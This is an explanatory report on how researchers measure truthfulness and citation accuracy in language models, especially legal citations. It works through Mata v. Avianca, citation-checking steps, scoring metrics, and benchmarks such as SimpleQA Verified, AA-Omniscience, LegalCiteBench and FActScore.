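# Measuring whether language models tell the truth and cite correctly, in law and other high-stakes fields

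## What it means for an answer to be true and a citation to be correct

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of that text is false, and some cites books, articles or court decisions that do not exist or do not contain the information attributed to them. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination, and researchers have developed a range of methods for counting them. Much of this work concerns law. Court decisions are public records, so anyone can look up a legal citation, and a judge may write a public opinion when a lawyer gets one badly wrong.

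Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, wrote the best-known of these opinions, *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March 2023 with a filing that cited a string of decisions in his favour, several of them on whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. Steven Schwartz wrote the filing and got the cases from ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of the cases.

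On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points at issue. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. Schwartz later admitted that he had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not found it, but he did not tell the court where the cases came from until 25 May. Six of the cases did not exist. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth when the doubts first arose. He found that both had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

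The *Mata* order records that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, one of the fake cases, was real. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, so a model's own confirmation does not verify a citation. The order also records that nearly all the real cases in the filing failed to support the points for which the lawyers cited them. Both kinds of error have since become common. By 10 October 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 court cases involving AI-hallucinated material, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026).

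### Truth and support

Factuality means that a statement is true, whether or not the source supplied or cited supports it. Groundedness means that the source supports the statement, even if the source is wrong.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a system that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is true, because the Supreme Court held so in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. But *Miranda* is a 1966 decision on police interrogation and doesn't support the statement, so a lawyer who copied the citation into a brief would be misrepresenting the case.

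Conversely, an answer would be fully grounded but false if it cited a hoax preprint about the eye condition bixonimania and described the condition just as the preprint does. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and in hoax preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the listed funders included *The Lord of the Rings*. As she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, chatbots still began to suggest bixonimania as a possible diagnosis, usually after ruling out more likely ones and being told about long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed article cited it as well.

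Published hallucination rates differ in how they count false statements and incorrect citations, so a rate means little without its definition. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. They also use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do, requiring the source to be the governing law and not just a document that contains the claim. When *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compares generations of ChatGPT, it counts only citations that lead to no real case or to a case with a different name. LexisNexis has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board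 of Education* would be hallucination-free, even when the case was irrelevant.

### The parts of a citation, and what to check

American case citations follow a fixed pattern, which is a large part of why they are so easy to check and, unfortunately, so easy to imitate. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, takes this one apart:

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

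The case name comes first, followed by the volume number, 217, and the abbreviated name of the reporter, a published series of decisions. "F.R.D." stands for *Federal Rules Decisions*. The opinion begins on page 309. Page 322 is the pinpoint, or pincite, the exact page that is supposed to support the claim. The brackets contain the court, here the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and the year.

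A person or program checking such a citation should answer five questions in order, because a "no" to an early one usually makes the rest pointless.

1. Does the source exist? For *Varghese*, the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it had not. A database search usually settles the matter, though free databases have gaps and a failed search is not proof of invention. A successful search is not quite proof of existence either. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis at first took in its full text, with live links to further fake cases, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts. The companies removed it within days.

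2. Do the name and the number match? Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that volume and page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

3. Is the quotation there? A lawyer in a real court filing quoted *Zubulake* as holding that "the duty to supervise is nondelegable". The case is genuine and the citation is accurate. The idea also fits the general principles in the *Zubulake* rulings, but Verma reports that the wording does not appear in this opinion.

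4. Does the cited page support the claim? This is a separate question from the last one. A quotation with one word swapped for a synonym is wrong even if the page supports the point, and deleting a false quotation does nothing for a false claim. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer who had used an AI tool filed a corrected brief without the false quotation marks; the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports, stayed where they were.

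5. Is it still good law? Courts overrule earlier decisions. Magesh and colleagues show an answer from LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, that relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court has overturned and which merely describes *Casey*. *Reynolds* even carried a favourable symbol from the citator, the service that records how later courts have treated a decision. So it is not enough to check the status of the case named in the citation. The checker has to find out where the rule came from and whether that decision still stands.

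The questions get harder to check further down the list. An index of cases is enough for the first two. The third requires the full text, the fourth requires someone who understands both the page and the claim, and the fifth requires a record of what courts have decided since. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five types that cover the first four questions: non-existent case, mismatched name, wrong pinpoint, misquotation and misrepresented content. They have no type for overruled law, so a checker could score perfectly on their test and still approve a brief that relies on *Casey*.

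### Retrieval and model judges

Most products that promise reliable citations use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without retrieval, a model answers from memory, which researchers call a closed-book setting. If asked when a court decided an obscure case, it may give a year that is merely plausible, because it generates plausible text. A RAG system first converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), searches a database for documents with similar embeddings, and adds the best matches to the model's input before the model answers. This helps a lot when the system retrieves the right document. But a document with similar text may not be relevant law, which depends on the jurisdiction and the date, and the model can still misread what it receives. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is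 fictional. The answer credited him with a real decision written by a Judge Brinkema. The system probably retrieved that decision because it used the word "judge" nine times and had a plaintiff called William Luther.

Studies in this area also often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. An expert needs several minutes to read a cited page and decide whether it supports a claim, and a study may need thousands of such decisions, so researchers often give a model the claim and the source text and ask for a verdict. The judge may, however, accept a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Verma gave models a passage quoting a decision about the Trump casinos, which said that "statements must be analyzed in context", but changed the page cited from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition among Atlantic City hotels. OpenAI's GPT-5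 accepted the citation and, in explaining why, attributed to page 371 a sentence that is not on it. It gave this sort of reason for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A model judge's mistakes affect the results of any study that relies on it, so the study's figures deserve trust only as far as the researchers have compared the judge's verdicts with those of people.

### Scoring a checker

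A checker, whether a person, a database or a model, can pass a wrong citation or flag a correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker reviews 1,000 citations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct citations | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 80 of 170, or about 47%. The false positive rate is the share of correct citations that it wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure,

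F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to about 59%. It is low whenever either of the two is low. A checker that flagged everything would have perfect recall and be no use at all, which is why recall should never appear alone.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 citations of which only 10 are wrong, it catches 8 of them and, with the same 10% false positive rate, wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Its precision drops from 47% to about 7%. Researchers usually build tests with a far higher share of errors than a careful brief would contain. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, about a quarter of the citations are false (1,107 of 4,499), and they note that the mix does not reflect real rates. Precision and F1 from such a test will be higher than a law firm would see on its own documents, even if recall and the false positive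 rate stay the same.

### Why some fields tolerate less error

A wrong answer in professional work can do more harm than a wrong film date because someone acts on it, often on behalf of a person who cannot check it. A lawyer who signs a federal filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. If the cases are fake, Castel observed, the opponent spends money exposing them and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. In medicine, people consult chatbots alongside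 a doctor and sometimes instead of one, and Scientific American notes that the consequences have in rare cases included death. In finance, a wrong figure can enter a loan decision or a trade before anyone checks it against the document it supposedly came from.

Professional documents also contain many claims and citations, any of which could be wrong. If 1% of citations are bad and errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one. An error rate that seems excellent for a single answer can therefore be unacceptable for a document that a court expects to be entirely correct.

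### What each kind of study can answer

No single method covers all of this. The main ones differ in which question they can settle:

- Closed-book tests measure what a model gets right from memory, and whether it declines to answer when it does not know.
- Claim-by-claim checking splits a long answer into separate statements and measures what share of them are true or supported.
- Database lookup measures how many citations lead to a real case with the right name.
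- Planted-error tests insert known mistakes into real documents, and so measure how many a checker catches and how often it raises a false alarm.
- Audits of legal research products and of web-searching assistants measure how often a finished system goes wrong on realistic questions.
- Court records show which errors reached a judge and got noticed. They cannot give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which the errors went undetected.
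- Experiments with lawyers and law students measure whether people do better or worse work with the tools, and surveys record how they use them.
- A trial inside one workplace measures how often one tool fails on that workplace's own documents, which is usually what a firm deciding whether to rely on it needs to know.

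## Tests of what models know without looking anything up

Most closed-book tests, in which a model answers from memory, are long lists of short factual questions, each with one agreed answer. The best known is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, when older trivia sets had become too easy to distinguish leading models. Most of its 4,326 questions are obscure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reprints several, including questions about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (24 June 1896) and the famous drummer who opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker).

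Because the answers are short, a model judge can grade them cheaply. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns one of three grades. Haas and colleagues explain the grades to their judge with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

- **Correct:** the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Malia and Sasha", followed by a remark that the model would have to double-check, is still correct.
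- **Incorrect:** the response commits to something false. A model that suggests the name James and advises the user to confirm it is wrong, because a hedge does not excuse a false answer.
- **Not attempted:** the response never commits. This includes "I don't know", and also a list of possible pairs of names with no choice between them. Otherwise a model could list every plausible answer and get credit for one.

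To find responses that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade each response ten times with a lot of randomness. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. In one, the model said it could not find a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, who does exist. That could be a false statement or an admission of ignorance. They added examples to the judge's instructions so that it would consistently grade such responses as not attempted.

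### Errors in the answer key

The reference answers can be wrong too. Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Many of the questions they removed were repetitive. For example, the original had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They attribute the repetition to badly designed incentives for the question writers. They dropped another 809 questions because the websites with the answers had restricted how AI companies may use their content.

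When 1,218 questions remained, the researchers compared the original reference pages with what search-equipped models found. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one well-sourced answer, corrected others where they could, and removed 44 more because the sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. About one in eight of the 1,218 questions therefore had no dependable answer.

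The original rules also required numbers to match to the last significant figure. A model that answered 8,333 when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues instead set an acceptable range for each number, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The model had not changed, but gains of that size between one model and the next are often reported as news.

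Cleaning up the test also made it easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and at the end they discarded questions that every leading model got right. A score of 55 therefore doesn't mean that a model gets about half of the ordinary facts people ask for wrong. The selection may also have affected the ranking. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each scored at least 4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher, although Gemini 2.0 Flash had also been used to select questions.

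### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

SimpleQA's main score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. Two results from Haas and colleagues, converted to counts per 1,000 questions, show what this score favours.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Attempted answers that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
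| GPT-4o | 344 | 626 | 30 | 35.5% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 54.1% | 28.3 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on both accuracy and F1, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 would be a much better choice for someone who acts on the answers without checking them.

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, as in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a large part of why models make things up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), summarising the argument, says the scoring reinforces overconfidence when developers refine their models after the initial training.

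The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

if it answers. Suppose also that the people running the test want models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident. They should set *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then pays when

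*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90%, and 99 for 99%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

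The derivation is sound, but there are several objections to relying on it. One is that a penalty magnifies errors in the answer key. On an invented test of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong reference answers, a model that answered every question correctly would score 970 − 270 = 700 at a threshold of 90%. At 99% it would score 970 − 2,970 = −2,000, far below a model that never answered. Given what Haas and colleagues found in SimpleQA, a 3% error rate is not pessimistic, so the high thresholds that would suit legal work require a much more accurate answer key than most tests have.

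Scoring may also be only part of the cause. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal signals of ten small open models given questions they could not answer, for example because a necessary document was missing. Just before each response, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin an answer over words that begin an admission of ignorance. This balance differed between answerable and unanswerable questions well beyond chance, so the models had some internal sign that they could not answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small add-on trained on the internal signals decided correctly 12 percentage points more often, which shows that the models were not making full use of those signals. This is what one would expect if training had taught them to guess, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but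 a fault in how the models combine their signals would produce much the same result. A new scoring rule will help only if developers also train models on it.

It also matters who sets the threshold for abstaining. An abstention burdens the user too, who still has to find the answer, and a trade-off between errors and abstentions that suits a pub quiz is plainly wrong for an appeal brief.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

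Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a test that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues describe its first version, AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system drafts the questions from authoritative sources and revises them. For example, one draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to the 2020 case from the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Jackson and colleagues also filter out easy questions by trying them on leading models.

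The models get no tools, and an instruction to answer only if they are confident. A model judge then sorts the responses into four groups, with an extra grade for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. From the counts of correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstaining (*a*) responses, Jackson and colleagues calculate

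Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index uses the penalty rule described above with a threshold of 50%. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it is wrong as often as it is right or if it declines every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declines every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested.

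The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The following example uses three invented models and 1,000 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
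| Model A | 600 | 236 | 164 | 236/400 = 59% | 236/836 = 28% | 36.4 |
| Model B | 500 | 20 | 480 | 20/500 = 4% | 20/520 = 4% | 48.0 |
| Model C | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59/100 = 59% | 59/959 = 6% | 84.1 |

A and C have the same hallucination rate, but 28% of A's answers are wrong, compared with 6% of C's. C rarely abstains on questions it cannot answer, but there are few such questions.

The choice between B and C depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, C is far ahead. At a 90% threshold the penalty is 9, and C leads by only 369 points to 320. At 95% the penalty is 19, and B leads by 120 points to −221. They tie at a threshold of about 91%. A lawyer who would rather get ten abstentions than one false statement should therefore be close to indifferent between them, though neither the index nor the hallucination rate would show this.

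In the first results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. The ranking varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and xAI's Grok 4 in health, according to Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

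Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 67 and 79% of questions right. The difference between those two figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, close to those of the invented models A and C, although only around 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

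Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have 4% at particular settings, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining to answer most questions, so the rate should be read alongside the model's accuracy.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. If it then learns the answer to one of the 9 and gets 80 right, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). In the company's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so its overall score would fall by about 0.04 points. For professional use, two figures are more useful together: the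 share of the model's given answers that are wrong and the share of questions it declines.

### Recalling case law

A lawyer usually needs a citation as well as an answer, and a few tests ask for case law directly. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. In one of its tasks, a model received the citation and year of a real case and had to state the case's main holding, the legal point that the court decided. Having lawyers check every response would have been slow, so Dahl and colleagues asked each model twice and treated contradictory responses as a sign of hallucination. At least one of two contradictory responses must be wrong, but the method misses errors when both responses are wrong and agree, so it gives only a minimum estimate of how often models hallucinate.

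Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these responses against Westlaw while building their own dataset. The consistency method had rated 115 of them free of hallucination, but the Westlaw check found only 42 that were. The 42 are not an accuracy rate, because Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured responses that the original labels had passed. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is a weak check because models often repeat the same false holding.

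*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) is a much larger test, with 23,646 questions built from 1,000 recent US court opinions. It tested 21 models, none of which had access to search. The questions fall into five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | List the cases that a court cited, given a research question drawn from its opinion | 0.06 to 6.80 |
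| Citation completion | List the rest of those cases, given some of them | 0.83 to 6.35 |
| Error detection | Find and correct wrong volume numbers, page numbers or reporters in a paragraph | 41.08 to 75.59 |
| Case matching | Name the case that an anonymised set of facts comes from | 34.62 to 74.00 |
| Case verification | Decide whether a named case is the right one, and correct it if not | 67.04 to 96.07 |

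Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the first two tasks, and no model reached 7. Neither size nor legal training made much difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.82 on retrieval, while a version about a ninth of its size scored 1.47. SaulLM-54B, trained on legal text, was the best at detecting errors but scored only 3.77 on retrieval.

The low scores show that the models couldn't reproduce a court's list of authorities from memory, but a score of 6.80 does not mean that 93% of the citations were fake. The reference list contains only the cases that one court cited, so a real and relevant case that the court did not cite counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues also capped responses at 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, which leaves room for perhaps twenty full citations, and an opinion may cite many more. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model that was also among the 21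 being tested, although much of the scoring for these two tasks was a simple match of volume and page numbers.

The high scores on the verification task are harder to trust. Mistral-7B, a small general model, scored 96.07, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 90.81. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37. The smaller models are very unlikely to know more case law than Claude, since the DeepSeek model scored 0.06 on retrieval. They could score this high by habitually giving one verdict, if that verdict is usually correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking citations than at recalling them, which may well be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

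They also report a "misleading answer rate" for the retrieval, completion and matching tasks. This is the share of low-scoring responses in which the model named a specific case or citation instead of admitting that it did not know. Like the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, it leaves out the model's successes. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5 mini. The instructions surely contributed, because each model was told to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant citations directly, with no mention of declining.

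Chen and colleagues therefore reran the first two tasks on three open models, with an added instruction not to guess. The rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, and only from 100% to 98% for Mistral-7B. The number of correct citations did not rise for any of the three. Such an instruction evidently works on some models and not others, so a lawyer should not count on it to prevent invented cases.

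### Whether memory matters when tools can search

Nobody needs to memorise the volume and page where a case begins, because databases store this information and most working legal products search a database before they answer. Search also makes general tests of recall much easier. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and they say the test should only be used to measure memory. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to systems with access to a legal database.

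They argue that memory is still worth testing because search is sometimes absent, incomplete or bypassed. The version of ChatGPT that Steven Schwartz used in *Mata* had no search tool, and a model that has one can still find nothing useful, then either say so or fill the gap from memory. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well. In one of the company's examples, a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never heard of it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find irrelevant pages. Similarly, a model that doesn't recognise the name of a legal doctrine might search for the ordinary meaning of the words.

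Both arguments are reasonable, but neither makes a recall score a good guide to a research product. The number of citations a model can recite matters very little once it has a database. Whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know matters more, because that may be the only thing that prevents it from inventing a case when a search fails. But a model that abstains sensibly when it has no documents might behave differently when given ten irrelevant ones, and a closed-book test can't show whether it does.

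### Eight generations of ChatGPT

In LegalCiteBench, the model has to reproduce a judge's choice of cases, but people who draft with ChatGPT usually let it choose the cases itself. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of drafting in the same paper as their benchmark for citation checkers. They took court filings that contained AI-generated fake citations, worked out prompts that could have produced such filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. One prompt describes a woman who cannot afford court fees and wants to contest a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny her a waiver. The model has to write a formal objection that cites relevant cases.

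The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and Liu and colleagues checked them all in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). These rates are minimums, because a citation to a real case counted as correct even if the case did not support the claim.

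The 8,000 citations, spread across eight models and 92 prompts, average about 11 per document. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's best error rate, and about a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in particular documents, which would lower both figures, but filing one of these drafts unchecked would still be a considerable risk with either model.

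It isn't clear why the rate went back up. Obscurity alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.1's result. Newer models do cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are presumably harder to remember, but the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and included the model with the lowest error rate. The median case cited by one GPT-4o model had 105 later citations, while the typical case GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with over 500.

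The models most likely worked without search. Liu and colleagues describe no search tool in this experiment, and they label nearly all the models with dated names such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", which OpenAI uses in its interface for software developers. Models there do not search the web unless a developer turns search on. The experiment therefore probably measures what these models do from memory when asked to write a legal document. Someone using the same model on the ChatGPT website, which can search, might get fewer fake cases.

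It also covers only a limited set of models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson restrict their conclusion to free and low-cost models in a blog post about the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the series stops in November 2025. Models have become much better at recalling facts since then. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen from 39% to 79%, on a harder set of questions. The earlier results give some reason to doubt that fake citations have declined to match. GPT-5, the model just before GPT-5.1, answered 51% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, against 34% for GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 produced bad citations at about five times GPT-4o's lowest rate.

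## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short factual question has one answer to grade. A page of legal advice may contain thirty statements, most of them true, and a single verdict on the page would hide the difference between one error and ten. Even a sentence is often too large a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in ChatGPT's average sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Researchers therefore split a long answer into single claims and grade each of them. The usual procedure has five steps:

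1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. A model usually does this. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "he" becomes a name.
2. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, and anything irrelevant to the question.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim in a fixed source such as Wikipedia, on the web, or in a document supplied with the question.
4. Label each claim supported, contradicted or not found.
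5. Combine the labels into a score, most simply the share of claims that are supported.

### Four claims about a lease

Suppose an invented lease contains these terms:

*After the first twelve months, the tenant may end this lease by giving two months' written notice, provided that no rent is owing. The landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days of the tenant's departure, less the cost of repairing any damage.*

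The tenant asks a chatbot about moving out and gets this answer:

*These are fairly generous terms. You can end the lease after twelve months if you owe no rent. You have to give three months' notice. The landlord must return your deposit within 30 days of your departure, and must pay you interest on it.*

The first sentence is an opinion, so it drops out. Four claims remain.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
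| The tenant can end the lease after twelve months if no rent is owing | Supported |
| The tenant has to give three months' notice | Contradicted (it is two) |
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of departure | Supported |
| The landlord must pay interest on the deposit | Not found |

The score is 2 out of 4, or 50%. But other ways of carrying out the procedure give quite different scores for the same answer.

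| Change to the procedure | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Split the first claim in two: the twelve months, and the condition about rent | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Merge the first two claims into one | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Leave out claims labelled "not found" | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Lose "if no rent is owing" while splitting | 1 of 4 | 25% |

In the last row, a strict judge marks a correct statement as wrong because splitting the answer removed the statement's condition. Losing a qualifier can also hide an error. If the chatbot had said the tenant would get the "whole" deposit back, it would have been wrong, because the landlord can deduct the cost of repairs. The claim would still pass if splitting removed the word "whole".

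Models seem to split ordinary text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 machine-written claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context. But that is a small sample of biographies and answers on science and geography, and legal text has far more conditions and exceptions. Accurate splitting also doesn't settle how finely to split, since the 50% and the 60% above both come from faithful lists of claims.

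### From biographies to web search

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this kind of scoring popular. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected lists of claims that a model had drafted, and other freelancers labelled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant, using Wikipedia as the source. For an answer *y*,

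*f*(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the questions it answered. Abstentions don't count. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to this. A body of case law, with its dissents and conflicting rulings, often does not.

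InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. All three systems made more errors towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones. Tests with short answers can therefore miss some errors.

The published scores count irrelevant claims against the model, which makes a large difference. About 15% of Perplexity AI's output was irrelevant, often because it had copied search results about something else. If irrelevant claims were excluded, Perplexity AI would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%.

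Min and colleagues also examined 30 of Perplexity AI's claims that freelancers had labeled unsupported. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, Perplexity AI called the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's pitcher of the year, but he had been its pitcher of the week. Another 7 were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. The freelancers were wrong about 3. They missed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, for instance, because only the newspaper's page mentioned it, not his own.

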